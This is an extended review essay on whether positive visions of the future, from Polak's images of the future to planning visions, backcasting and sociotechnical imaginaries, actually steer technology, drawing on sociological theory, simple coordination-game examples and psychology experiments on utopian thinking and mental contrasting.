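# Do positive visions of the future help steer technology? The evidence, and what it implies for AI strategy

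## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Many people who plan for the long term, in energy, cities and lately artificial intelligence, believe that describing a good future makes a society more likely to reach it. The description may be a book, a national energy plan, a council's picture of its city in twenty years, or an essay on how things could go well after very capable AI arrives. Whether this belief is true matters for how these people spend their time, because a month spent describing a good future could have gone into forecasting or regulation instead.

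The modern version of the claim comes largely from Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist. Polak was Jewish and spent years of the Second World War in hiding in the Netherlands. Elise Boulding (1970), in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West*, writes that he came out of it determined to show that the young could still dream. Boulding, a peace activist, translated his main work, a history of Western civilisation published in Dutch in 1955 and in English, as *The Image of the Future*, in 1961. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Polak, Fred*, the book's thesis is that positive images of the future preceded and accompanied every great period of change, from classical Greece to the rise of parliamentary democracy, and guided and motivated that change. As Boulding restates the mechanism in *Why Imagine The Future?*, images of what does not yet exist shape people's intentions,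 and through daily choices families, firms and nations move toward what they imagine. Polak also thought that the modern West was losing its capacity to picture a wholly different future, which would be a practical danger if his theory is right. *Midwives of the future*, a history of post-war futurism, places Polak, the urbanist Lewis Mumford and the Bouldings among a handful of intellectuals whose ideas made the future a utopian category again.

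In the 1970s, energy researchers made the idea more technical. Instead of projecting past demand forward, Amory Lovins and others started from an energy system they preferred, one that used neither fossil fuels nor nuclear power, and worked back from it to the present. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) traces this approach through John Robinson, who presented "energy backcasting" as a method of policy analysis in 1982, to later work on sustainable housing, land use and transport. City planners instead got the idea of visions mostly from management books. *Visioning in Strategic Planning* (Shipley, 1997), a doctoral thesis, says the practice became firmly established in North American planning in about 1989. By 1995, British guidelines required regional planners to provide a strategic vision.

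The claim is newer in AI strategy, the study of how governments, companies and others should handle the arrival of very capable AI. One proposal is the philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia", a halfway stage that need not be ideal itself but from which people would probably go on to reach something close to the best possible outcome.

### What the words mean

The claim is hard to test partly because "vision" has so many meanings. In *Vision and Visioning in Planning*, Shipley and Newkirk (1999) reviewed ten to fifteen years of planning literature and found as many as twenty. They sorted these into substantive meanings, where a vision is a product such as a document, and procedural ones, where visioning is something people do together. In Shipley's thesis, the substantive meanings include divine prophecy, goals for a region in twenty years' time, a set of policies, a set of values, and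 simple approval, as when someone says that planners should have a broader vision. The procedural meanings include team building, leadership, manipulating the public, and hallucination. Shipley found seven of the twenty meanings in a short political passage that used the word four times, each time somewhat differently.

Studies of "vision" can cover such different things that we learn little about one case from another. When the Regional Municipality of Waterloo in Ontario began a visioning exercise in 1990, its planners asked residents for pictures of a desirable future. Most residents wanted to talk about policy, and the region ended up publishing "Vision Principles", which were in effect criteria for later decisions. Baron Haussmann's plan for Paris, another favourite example of vision in planning, by contrast laid out actual streets.

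A narrower definition of "vision" works better for testing the claim. Here, a vision is a description of a future that its authors want, meant to influence what people do now. This excludes statements of present values and prophecies of what will happen whatever anyone does. A utopia counts only if its author intends people to move toward it, which is roughly the distinction Mumford drew between utopias of escape and utopias of reconstruction.

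Visions overlap with scenarios, which have a tidier literature. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. For a country's electricity supply in 2050, a forecast gives the likely demand. An exploratory scenario describes a possible future, such as one in which gas imports stop, so that people can prepare for it, whether or not its authors want it. A normative scenario describes in detail a future its authors judge desirable, such as one in which the country burns no fossil fuel.

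The boundaries between these types blur a little in practice. One study can contain several, and Kok and colleagues (2011) note that the value-laden scenarios in backcasting sometimes describe undesirable futures to steer away from.

Backcasting means describing a desirable future and then working backwards to the steps that could lead there. Robinson's own definition, as quoted on the website of The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, is more modest than many later uses of the word. It concerns "how desirable futures can be obtained", and involves working back from the end-point to find out whether the future is physically feasible. It does not imply that publishing the analysis makes that future any likelier. A backcast could succeed completely by showing that a country could do without oil, even if it influenced nobody. According to Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, practitioners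 turned in the early 1990s to involving stakeholders and winning support for putting the results into practice.

### Three claims in one

The strong claim combines three events: somebody writes a vision, other people come to share it, and somebody builds something different as a result. Each can happen without the next, and Shipley's material includes examples of failure at every stage. In Clifton, New Jersey, a "Future Vision Project" produced a report in 1990 that listed the community's concerns but contained no vision. According to a 1993 article, the visioning exercise in Little Rock, Arkansas, had "achieved its most important goal" because it had caught citizens' imagination and created a forum for decisions. Even if it had, that shows only that people shared the vision. London, Ontario, got further. Hundreds of residents took part over three years, and the city's official plan included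 strong environmental policies as a result. Less than a year after the plan was approved, residents were objecting that the city was not honouring it.

A vision can also change what gets built without being widely shared. Shipley points out that the famous urban plans, including Haussmann's Paris and L'Enfant's Washington, were mainly the work of individuals, not communities. Haussmann had an emperor's backing and did not need everyone to share his vision. So agreement on a vision among workshop participants, even when well documented, is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to change what gets built.

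It helps, then, to ask of any reported success how far along it lies. Four steps cover most of what researchers have measured:

1. Attitudes and intentions. People who meet the vision think differently about the problem, want something new, or say they will act. Questionnaires and interviews pick this up.
2. Networks and money. People form alliances, start research programmes, hire staff, or win budgets that refer to the vision.
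3. Laws and plans. A parliament, ministry, council or standards body writes the vision, or part of it, into rules that bind someone.
4. Technology in use. People build, buy and run different things, or use the same things differently.

Quist's framework for following up backcasting projects comes close to the first three. It covers learning (whether participants now frame the problem and its solutions differently), networks (who does what, with whose resources) and institutionalisation (changes in rules and accepted practice, and resistance to those changes). The strong claim is about a further step, technology in use. Steering technology means changing which technologies people build, or how they use them, compared with what would have happened anyway.

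The steps need not come in order; a product can spread with no law behind it. But effects on the early steps are quicker and easier to detect, so more of the evidence is about them. A questionnaire takes an afternoon, while an energy system takes decades to replace. Quist found that, before 2007, evaluations of participatory backcasting had mostly looked at methods, or at what participants learned shortly afterwards. One had gone back after three years, and none had measured impact after five years or more. So many studies could report positive findings while the strong claim remained almost untested.

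### Four ways of being misled

Even if a study looks at technology in use and finds that the world now resembles the vision, readers could still draw the wrong conclusion in at least four ways.

Evidence that a vision changed something needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the vision. If a town adopts a vision of becoming a cycling town and cycling doubles, the vision doesn't explain the increase if cycling also doubled in neighbouring towns without one. Quist lists outside events that can help or hinder a project's after-effects, including crises, technical breakthroughs, shifts in market demand and the entry or exit of powerful players. Any of these could produce the hoped-for change alone. The best remedy is to compare the results with those of similar places or people who had no vision. If no such comparison is available, the next best option is to carefully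 reconstruct the rival causes, though this depends much more on the researcher's judgement.

It is also easy to remember only the visions that came true. Shipley describes a promotional video in which the consultant Joel Barker credits the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's survival of Auschwitz to a vision of himself alive after the war. Shipley answers that countless people who died there must have dreamt just as hard of freedom. Lists of successful companies and cities have the same flaw, though they are less offensive. A list of visions compiled before their outcomes were known, including those that failed, would help.

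A vision can also follow a change that is already under way. One of Shipley's contacts reported that a municipality held its "visioning meeting" after it had finished the planning document, solely to satisfy a legal requirement to consult the public. The vision would have matched the plan closely without having influenced it. Less cynical cases are probably more common, since people tend to find a future attractive and worth writing about once it has begun to look possible. It therefore matters whether the vision appeared before or after people began funding and building the technology.

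The last error is to confuse an accurate forecast with influence. In Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, citizens of the year 2000 pay with a "credit card", but the match does not by itself show that any banker got the idea from Bellamy. Showing influence requires evidence that people knew the vision, cited it or argued over it, and decided differently because of it.

The opposite error is to dismiss an account of the future because it didn't come true, when it may still have mattered a great deal. The usual example is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that used a computer model to project population and resource use. Goeminne and Mutombo argue that readers misjudged it by treating it as a prediction, when it showed where trends would lead if nothing profound changed. Its main effect, they say, was to start a debate. But the report was a warning, not a positive vision. If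 a warning can have this much influence, a fair test of a positive vision should sometimes compare it with a good warning rather than with no account of the future at all.

These errors rest on a way of arguing that no evidence could disprove. Shipley found that most accounts of successful visioning were circular, because they called a vision good if it worked and not good enough if it didn't. Shipley added that the practice might still be useful and many of the claims true. But anyone who makes the claim must be able to say in advance what would count as failure.

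Polak's thesis is hard to support by this standard. It contrasts confident ages that had strong images of the future with a modern West whose images had withered, so it is more than a list of successes. But the direction of cause is unclear. A society that is growing richer and more powerful will probably produce hopeful images of its future, and a Europe that had just been through two world wars would produce fewer. The images "accompanied" the change as well as preceding it, which fits either explanation. Polak may still have been right, but nobody can rerun the Renaissance without its images of the future, and whole civilisations are too few and too different to compare. Smaller, more recent visions are much easier to check, because someone can still find the document, date it, interview the people who read it, and count what they built.

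## Theories of how a shared vision could change what gets built

Polak and Boulding described the mechanism only loosely. In their account, images of the future shape what people intend, and many daily choices add up to a change of direction. Sociologists have since described in more detail who does what once a vision appears. Suckert's *Back to the Future* (2022) reviewed three decades of sociological research on how people imagine the future, and found a growing field whose scholars seldom cite each other and have no clear common theory. Several theories describe much the same process in different words. They differ mainly on where a vision has its effect, which could be on what investors expect, how engineers design things, or what a whole country takes to be possible.

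### Prophecies that make themselves true

The oldest of these theories is Robert K. Merton's. In a 1948 essay, the American sociologist described a solvent bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can pay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a false belief about their situation come true by acting on it. This happens only in human affairs; as Merton pointed out, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

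Expectations can affect how widely a technology is adopted, but not its physical limits. Drivers buy electric cars if they expect to find chargers, and companies build chargers if they expect drivers to buy electric cars. But expectations don't change how much energy a given battery chemistry can store.

Two firms are deciding whether to invest in compatible technologies, such as hydrogen lorries and hydrogen filling stations. Investing costs each firm 4 and brings in 10 if both invest, but nothing if the other doesn't. A firm that thinks the other will invest with probability p expects a profit of 10p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.4. If both firms start at 0.3, each expects a loss of 1, so neither invests and each firm's pessimism about the other proves correct. If a government then publishes a vision of hydrogen freight that raises both estimates to 0.5, each firm expects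 a profit of 1, so both invest and each makes 6. This is steering in the full sense, because neither firm would have invested without the vision.

With different numbers, a firm's belief about its partner no longer affects whether it invests. If investing costs 12, the firm loses 2 even when it is certain its partner will invest, so it doesn't invest. If instead the firm gains its 10 whatever its partner does, it invests regardless of what it expects. A vision published beforehand would then match the outcome without having contributed to it.

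Even when coordination is the obstacle, a shared vision changes what firms build only if it raises their confidence in their partners past the threshold for acting. If that threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.5, tripling a firm's confidence from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing, and neither does raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. So a survey showing that a vision made people more confident is weak evidence that it changed what they built, unless we also know how much confidence they needed.

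The vision also has to reach both firms. If only the lorry maker takes it seriously, the lorry maker invests alone and loses 4. Each firm needs some reason to think the other has read and believed the same document, which is an argument for publishing visions widely. Adding partners makes this much harder. If a project needs five other firms, and each seems 80% likely to invest independently of the rest, the chance that all five do so is about 33%, which is below the threshold. To reach it, each firm would have to seem about 83% likely to invest.

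A subsidy of 2 would also get the firms to invest, because it halves the cost and lowers the threshold to 0.2, below their original 0.3. So would a contract that binds each firm only if the other signs, and it would be more reliable than an inspiring document. Visions should therefore matter most when several parties would gain by moving together, none would gain by moving alone, and they are too numerous or too unfamiliar with each other to sign a contract. These conditions are fairly narrow, though new infrastructure and technical standards often meet them.

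The effect of a vision also depends on who publishes it. Suckert describes work by Benjamin Braun on the European Central Bank, which came to use public statements about the future as an explicit policy tool. Unlike most who publish visions, the bank can act on its own forecasts, since it sets interest rates and buys bonds. A council's vision of a cycling town is more believable if its budget already includes the cycle lanes, but then the budget may explain most of what gets built.

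### How a promise becomes a requirement

The firms in the example know what they would be building, but often nobody knows yet, and the vision comes from researchers who want money to find out. The sociologist Harro van Lente studied this situation and helped found the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract money, allies and obligations. In *Promising technology* (1993), he claims that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels.

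*Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation in Technology Development and Technology Assessment* (Schulz-Schaeffer, 2012) summarises the steps as van Lente and Arie Rip later set them out. At first a promise is little more than rhetoric. Then scientists, funders and firms see something in it for themselves, and each says what they would expect from the technology. In doing so, they take up positions and form links with one another. Their expectations become more specific and imply technical requirements, which go onto research agendas. Results then lead to new and narrower promises, and the cycle begins again.

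One group's promise can become a requirement for others. If a laboratory tells a ministry that its new membrane could halve the cost of making hydrogen, an official may write "half the current cost" into the next call for proposals. Every laboratory that wants the money must then explain how it will reach that figure, including those that thought it far-fetched. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe a related effect, in which promises make a new technology look necessary, or at least highly desirable. A firm that doubts the promise may still join in because it expects its competitors to.

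There is good evidence for the early part of this process. Schulz-Schaeffer cites many studies in which visions mobilised people and resources. Suckert reviews one study which found that promises helped to coordinate venture capital and research funding for biomedical technology in Australia. Another concluded that favourable visions of a European "bio-economy" became self-fulfilling because they aligned the EU's regulations and research policies in ways that helped the sector. These effects are on funding and rules, which come before technology in use. Van Lente's theory does not guarantee that the technology will work, since a requirement can organise a research field for ten years without the membrane ever working.

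Frans Berkhout, who studies innovation and the environment, treats a vision as a bid for allies. Its author offers a picture of the future to people whose help they need, and those people can accept it, refuse it or ask for changes. Unlike the spreading belief in Merton's account, the vision is something people negotiate over, so the version that finally attracts a coalition may differ from the original. Bakker, van Lente and Meeus, whose work Suckert also covers, saw something similar in hydrogen storage before there was a market. One group put forward technological visions, and another assessed them and chose between them. If this is right, a better description of the future will not help much unless it offers something to people who can build it.

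### When nobody knows the payoff

The firms in the two-firm example know that success is worth 10. The economic sociologist Jens Beckert considers investors in something truly new, who cannot calculate what success is worth because the future they are betting on has no track record. He argues that they rely instead on "fictional expectations", stories about how things will unfold, and act as if the stories were true. He calls these expectations fictional because investors accept an imagined world for a purpose, as readers of a novel do, and not because the stories are false.

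Carrigan's *The consequences of our expectations* lists the four effects that Beckert attributes to such expectations. They give people a common focus, and they shape the future by changing what people do now. They encourage innovation, because a story need not stay close to present reality. They also affect who gets resources, which gives people a motive to manipulate the expectations. *Clash of Visions* (Hausstein and Lösch, 2020) explains why Beckert ties these expectations to capitalism. Competition forces firms to look for future opportunities, and credit lets them spend money now that they hope to earn later.

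Belsunces, in *Sociotechnical Fictions*, likens the result to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but the comparison works only when belief can bring about what the story describes. Suppose a persuasive vision convinces each firm in the earlier example, where investing costs 12, that success is worth 30 and that the other firm is 50% likely to invest. The expected profit is now 15 − 12 = 3, so both invest. If success is still worth only 10, both lose 2 even when the project succeeds. The vision changed what they built, but the market will probably undo the change. Belsunces gives the blood-testing company Theranos as an example of a fiction that turned toxic. Its story raised a great deal of money, but investors' belief could not make the blood test work.

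Beckert's theory therefore implies that visions can matter in more situations, because they can change how much people expect to gain as well as how much they trust each other. It also implies that visions can do harm in more ways.

### Images in the heads of engineers

A vision might also affect the design of the technology itself, as Meinolf Dierkes, Ute Hoffmann and Lutz Marz argued. They studied technology at the WZB, a social science centre in Berlin, and used the term *Leitbild*, or guiding image, for a shared picture of a future technology that orients engineers and funders without central direction. *Leitbilder der Technik*, an essay for the Association of German Engineers, defines guiding images as a synthesis of what people think feasible and what they think desirable. The combination matters because engineers need both something they can work on and a reason to do it.

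As Schulz-Schaeffer sets out the argument, people who share a guiding image have a common vanishing point, as in a perspective drawing. They notice the same problems and judge solutions by similar standards, so their work fits together although nobody has told them to cooperate. The less anyone can foresee the results of a project, the more the image should matter, because there is little else to go on. Radical inventions should thus depend on visions more than incremental ones, where engineers mostly try to fix the known faults of an existing product. (Chip makers, for instance, derived their detailed plans from Moore's law, a past trend.)

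The Berlin group went further and argued that people could steer technology by deliberately reshaping its guiding images. Advocates of positive visions make almost exactly this claim today. Backcasting researchers adopted part of the idea, and Quist scored projects on how much guidance and orientation their visions gave.

Support for the theory that guiding images shape technology came mainly from historical case studies. Dierkes and Marz (1998), in *Leitbildzentriertes Organisationslernen und technischer Wandel*, concluded that guiding images had fundamentally shaped how organisations learned in all three cases they examined. Schulz-Schaeffer suspects, following the philosopher Armin Grunwald, that such findings are an artefact of hindsight. Histories of finished machines tend to leave out the guiding images that led to nothing. Several other studies found no direct effect of visions on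 development work. Marz and Dierkes (1992) themselves wrote that cultural filters, such as a company's image of itself, modify technical guiding images on their way into products. Mauz (2009), in *Technikgenese*, pursues a rival explanation, in which the working habits of particular organisations shape a technology as it develops.

Schulz-Schaeffer concludes that visions clearly affect whether people start and fund projects. They rarely guide the work afterwards, because they have too little detail to settle design decisions, such as how large the screen should be in a "ubiquitous computing" project.

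Schulz-Schaeffer proposes that scenes showing how the parts of an imagined world fit together could guide engineers where a slogan cannot. In 1991, for example, Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto published an article that included a story about a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock asks whether she wants coffee and whose pen sends a newspaper quotation to her office. The article became the founding text of ubiquitous computing, a field that later attracted large research budgets. Schulz-Schaeffer's proposal was a plan for research and did not report results. If it is correct, a detailed scenario of a desirable future is more likely to influence design than a stirring vision, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

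### What a whole country takes for granted

The largest-scale theory comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, who developed it by comparing national nuclear programmes. Their "sociotechnical imaginary" is a collectively held and institutionally supported vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. In Suckert's summary, these visions concern how a technology can serve the national interest. Governments often promote them, and they mobilise and coordinate political and business efforts to advance the technology.

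In rough outline, leaders first link a technology to an idea of what the nation is or should become. Ministries, agencies and schools then build that idea into their work. Eventually officials no longer need persuading, because they take for granted that a country like theirs pursues the technology, and anyone who proposes an alternative has to justify it. In this account, the vision changes which investments people consider and what they count as a gain, as well as raising the odds that a partner will invest.

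This theory may be the least encouraging for someone writing a vision now, because an imaginary belongs to institutions and takes years to become established. A document is at most a first step towards one, and the theory explains little about which documents become that first step.

### Visions as a cover for interests

All of these theories may have cause and effect backwards. Marx, as Suckert notes, regarded people's ideas as mere "echoes" of their material conditions and social position. The objection doesn't depend on Marxism, though. For example, a carmaker might decide to build electric cars, sign contracts for batteries, and then publish a vision of clean, quiet cities. The cars arrive and the cities get quieter, but the company's interest led to both the cars and the vision, and the company would have built the cars without the vision.

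According to a study in Suckert's review, the European Commission used economic models and striking graphics to promote a trade agreement with the United States while negotiating it, even though the size of the benefits was highly contested. Presumably the Commission already wanted the agreement before it used them. Hausstein and Lösch describe visions as economic assets, which some people are much better placed to use than others. Money, attention and connections make a vision more credible. This makes the effect of visions hard to measure, because the ones that come true will tend to be those of powerful people, who might have got their way anyway.

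However, the objection is weaker than it seems. In the two-firm example, the firms' interests are the same before and after the vision appears, and only the outcome differs. Both firms want to end up 6 ahead, but that interest is compatible with both investing and with neither investing. Interests alone determine the outcome when one party can succeed without the others. When the obstacle is coordination, interests allow more than one outcome, and something else has to select between them. Interests also explain why someone wrote a vision better than they explain why anyone else believed it.

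There is some direct evidence that stories about the future can change people's choices even when their interests stay the same. The sociologist David Gibson, again in Suckert's account, used recordings of the meetings in which President Kennedy's advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The group gradually dropped some of its initial scenarios, and its preference moved from an immediate air strike to a blockade as members worked out a convincing story of what would follow. American interests presumably did not change much in those few days. Kaplan and Orlikowski watched rival groups inside an equipment manufacturer promote opposing projections during an economic crisis. A projection's success depended less on its accuracy than on how coherently it connected the future to the firm's past and present. Both studies cover small groups working under time pressure, which is very different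 from how an energy system develops, but they make it hard to argue that such stories have no effect on decisions.

The author's interests still matter. Neither firm in the example has a reason to mislead the other, since a firm that stays out gains nothing if its partner invests. A company that sells equipment to both firms profits when they invest, whether or not the investment succeeds. Its vision might be sincere and even correct, but the firms should raise their estimates less in response to it than to a vision from one of them.

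### When visions compete

The discussion so far has assumed one vision at a time, but real technologies seldom develop that way. Kranenburg (2026) notes that several studies have found divergent visions competing for support for particular technical solutions. Two visions can easily be worse than one. Suppose each firm thinks the other is 70% likely to invest, well above the threshold of 40%. If there are two incompatible kinds of hydrogen tank, each with its own enthusiasts, and the odds divide evenly between them, the chance that the other firm picks any one design is only 35%. The expected profit from either design is then −0.5, so neither firm invests, even though both visions have made hydrogen more popular.

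One way to avoid this is to be vague. Everyone can agree on a "hydrogen economy" because each party can read its own plans into the phrase. But vagueness is a problem when firms need to coordinate, since two firms that share the phrase may still build parts that don't fit together. A vision broad enough to attract many allies may be too broad to guide what they build, while a precise one encourages rival visions. That may be why some visions visibly affect funding but have much fainter effects on products.

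Competing visions do not always cancel each other out. Hausstein and Lösch argue that change comes from the interplay of many visions, and that researchers who look only at the dominant one will misread that change. Rivalry can also expose weak promises before anyone has spent much on them, as the selection among hydrogen storage technologies perhaps did. Van Lente's later article *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012) describes technical developments as already saturated with formal and informal anticipations. The counterfactual for a new vision is therefore usually a world that still contains all the others.

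### What would count against these theories

Many of these ideas are hard to prove wrong. Hausstein and Lösch say in a footnote that when they call visions effective, they mean the power and functions of visions in practices of change, not cause and impact. That is a legitimate way to study visions, but it cannot show that they steer technology. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a shortage of resources, saying there was too little money or too much legislation, or that society was not ready. Since one can always imagine more resources, no failure counts against the promise. Shipley found the same circular reasoning among planners.

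The theories do make claims that could fail, provided someone writes the test down beforehand.

Merton's mechanism, applied to technology, requires that belief changes first and behaviour follows. Researchers could test this by asking firms, before and after a vision appears, how likely they think their partners are to invest. It would count against the theory if these estimates rose past the break-even point but investment did not increase, or if firms that had never heard of the vision invested just as much. A broader test of the prediction about coordination is whether visions make more difference to products that need partners than to products one firm can sell alone. If they don't, they are not supplying coordination.

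Van Lente's account would be weaker if people widely accepted and repeated a promise but no funder, firm or standards body ever turned it into a requirement. It would also be weaker if the requirements were older than the promise, because the promise would then merely describe what funders already wanted. The failure of the promised technology would not count against it. Berkhout's account would be weaker if a vision's supporters were simply the people who had backed the technology before the vision appeared, and if revising the vision's content never won or lost supporters.

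Testing the guiding-image theory requires comparing design teams. If the theory is right, teams that share an image should make more similar choices than teams that do not, even when they work in different companies. If designs followed each company's habits, regardless of the image its engineers professed, the working-practice explanation would be better. Researchers would have to record the images before the designs existed to avoid hindsight bias.

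Beckert's claim about investment would be wrong if investors gave similar sums to ventures with similar finances, whatever story each told, or if a new story moved funds only after a venture's finances had changed too. Jasanoff and Kim's concept is the hardest to test, because a researcher may infer the imaginary from the same policies it is supposed to explain. Evidence against it would have to show that countries with similar costs, resources and industries built much the same things even though their speeches, schoolbooks and official histories expressed different imaginaries.

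The sceptics' claim that visions only serve interests is also hard to disprove if they infer people's interests from what those people ended up doing. Sceptics should name the interests in advance, and should count it as evidence against their claim if groups with the same interests and costs build different things after encountering different visions.

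## Experiments on whether imagining a good future makes people act

Every theory of how visions steer technology depends on visions changing how some people behave. Psychologists can test this directly by showing a vision to people chosen at random and comparing them with people who weren't shown it. The comparison shows roughly what people would have done without the vision, which a history of whole civilisations cannot show. But such experiments work only on a small scale. Shipley and Michela, in *Can Vision Motivate Planning Action?* (2006), explain why they tested students instead of towns. A whole community usually takes part in a visioning exercise, which leaves nobody to compare it with, and withholding the exercise from some residents would be controversial because so many people already believe it works.

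### Nine extra seconds

Their experiments were among the first controlled tests of vision in planning. The researchers showed 101 first-year students a seven-minute video of a future in which bicycle paths ran across their campus and city. Half saw a version about nine seconds longer, in which the narrator listed six benefits of the paths, including safety, convenience and care for the environment. Some pairs of students then discussed the values in the video, while others discussed routes, physical obstacles and funding. Finally, everyone wrote a plan for promoting the paths and said how much extra tuition they would pay to support them.

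Students who heard the list said they had put more energy into the plan, a large gap of about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Raters who did not know which video each student had seen also found more effort and creativity in those students' plans. But only the students who heard the list and then discussed values offered more money, and the other three groups all offered about the same amount.

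The result is weaker than it looks. Each of the four groups sat in its own classroom, so one enthusiastic talker could have produced an apparent effect of the video. The list of six selling points also gave students material for the promotional plan they were about to write. Most importantly, every student saw the vision, so the experiment can show that one way of presenting a vision works better than another, but not that a vision works better than none.

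In a second experiment, the video described a light rail line. For some students, the narrator explained how the line would deliver its benefits, such as by having staff keep the trains clean. Others saw the same pictures with soft "new age" music. The explanation made students more confident that the benefits would follow, but it did not consistently change their support for the line. Shipley and Michela concluded that "we don't really know yet whether visioning works".

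### Writing about one's own utopia

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) included people who had no vision of a good future. It uses the sociologist Ruth Levitas's idea that a utopia can make people want to change their society, make them more critical of it, or give them an escape from it. If escape were the main effect, writing more utopias would be a poor way to change society.

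They began by surveying 341 people in the United States and Britain. People who valued utopian thinking were more eager to change society, but also more drawn to escapism. A survey can't show whether utopian thinking caused either, so the next study was an experiment with 201 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Three groups described their ideal society and then did slightly different follow-up tasks, while a fourth group went straight to questions about how much they wanted to do things like volunteer or donate to bring about change. On a seven-point scale, the people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 and the others averaged 4.34.

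That is a gap of 0.34 standard deviations, so about 63% of the utopia writers would score above the comparison group's average. The effects on criticism were somewhat larger. Utopia writers were 0.45 standard deviations less satisfied with their society and 0.50 standard deviations less inclined to think its arrangements fair. Their interest in escapism hardly differed from the comparison group's, so the link in the survey may exist only because imaginative people like both utopias and daydreams.

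When Fernando and colleagues pooled all their studies, the average effect on willingness to act rose to 0.66. But that average includes the surveys, where people who like thinking about utopias may simply be more politically active. The 0.34 from the experiment is a better guide to how a few minutes of writing about an ideal society might affect someone who would not otherwise have thought about one.

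### Why a pleasant fantasy can sap effort

Research on personal goals is much less encouraging. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen separates positive fantasies, in which people enjoy picturing success, from expectations, in which they judge success likely. In 2002, she and Doris Mayer reported that university graduates looking for work who fantasised more often about getting a good job had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less two years later. Those who had expected to succeed did better. This study can't establish cause because the graduates chose their own daydreams, but Oettingen and Heather Barry Kappes later assigned fantasies at random and found that positive ones lowered people's energy. Oettingen suggests that people enjoy the success in advance and then relax.

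Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, which means imagining a desired future and then comparing it with the present obstacles. In her experiments, people did not become more committed to their goals if they only imagined the good future ("indulging"), only thought about the present ("dwelling"), or thought about the present before the future. Mental contrasting mainly helps people who think they have a good chance of success. Those who think their chances are poor tend to let the goal go, which may well be sensible.

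There is fairly good evidence that the technique helps people reach personal goals. In 2021, Wang, Wang and Gai pooled 21 studies that combined mental contrasting with "if this happens, I will do that" plans. They found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation, but warned that publication bias may have inflated it. Changing an energy system is very different from losing weight, because a dieter can see the obstacle and act on it, while almost no single citizen has a good chance of decarbonising a country. If Oettingen is right about expectations, comparing a grand vision with the present could lead many people to drop the vision.

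In their last experiment, Fernando and colleagues tested the idea on whole societies, with 197 Americans in five groups. One comparison group described an ordinary day, and the other described the society they lived in. A third group described an ideal society. The last two described both the ideal society and the present one, in opposite orders. Everyone then briefly named American states from their outlines, as a distraction, and answered the same questions as before.

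People who described the ideal first, whether or not they then described the present, were more willing to act than the comparison groups. People who described the present first and then the ideal were no more willing than people who had not imagined an ideal. The order mattered, as Oettingen's work predicts. But people who only imagined the ideal were as willing to act as those who then contrasted it with the present. On Oettingen's account, the people who only imagined the ideal were indulging and should have gained nothing.

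Fernando and colleagues suggest that people can't think about an ideal society without comparing it to their own, so everyone who imagined a utopia was already doing mental contrasting. That may be true, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a modest advantage for contrasting. In the paper's abstract, they present the experiment as evidence that mental contrasting underlies the effect. In *More Than Idyll Speculation*, a review of their own work published a year later, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote more cautiously that they "did not find complete support" for this mechanism.

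According to Shipley and Michela, the standard city planning handbooks tell a community to take stock of its problems, then imagine an ideal future, then make a plan. The first two steps follow the order that had no effect in the experiment. The plan may still make the exercise work, since it brings the obstacles back after the vision. But in the bicycle experiment, the students who heard the list of benefits and then discussed obstacles and funding offered less money than those who then discussed values. Shipley and Michela speculate that dwelling on difficulties weakens a vision, which is nearly the opposite of Oettingen's advice. The two views may be compatible if obstacles motivate people only when they can do something about them, though none of these experiments tested this. The first-year students could do little about the route of a cycle path.

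### Hope and fear

In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of imagining a good and a bad climate future. They recruited 413 Americans who accepted that human activity was at least partly responsible for climate change. One group imagined a future in which people had largely dealt with the problem, chose three pictures that fitted it, such as a thriving coral reef, and wrote about it for at least three minutes. A second group did the same for a future in which people had not dealt with it. A comparison group skipped the task. Everyone then rated their intentions to do eight things, including signing petitions, protesting and using less energy.

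On the seven-point scale, people who imagined the good future averaged 4.01, those who imagined the bad future 3.80, and the comparison group, which had no task, 3.63. The good-future group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, very close to the result for general utopias. The bad-future group's smaller lead over the comparison group could easily be due to chance.

Daysh and colleagues then registered their predictions in advance and repeated the experiment with 444 people (the abstract says 440). They added a group that wrote about the present state of the climate. This time the results were quite different:

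- People who imagined the bad future averaged 3.96.
- People who wrote about the present averaged 3.93.
- People who imagined the good future averaged 3.62.
- People who did no task averaged 3.35.

Imagining the good future no longer had a reliable effect. Imagining the bad one beat no task by 0.45 standard deviations, but it did no better than a few minutes of writing about the present. (The paper's own estimates are hard to read here. It describes them as comparisons with the control group, but they match the gap between each group and the average of all the groups, so the simple averages are clearer.)

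Participants' answers about their emotions suggest why. The good future raised hope in both experiments, and hopeful people intended to do more. But in the second experiment it also made people less afraid, and fear correlated with intentions much more strongly than hope did (0.48 against 0.18). Daysh and colleagues estimate that, compared with doing no task, the good future added 0.11 to intentions through hope and subtracted 0.12 through fear. The bad future had the opposite pattern, raising fear and lowering hope.

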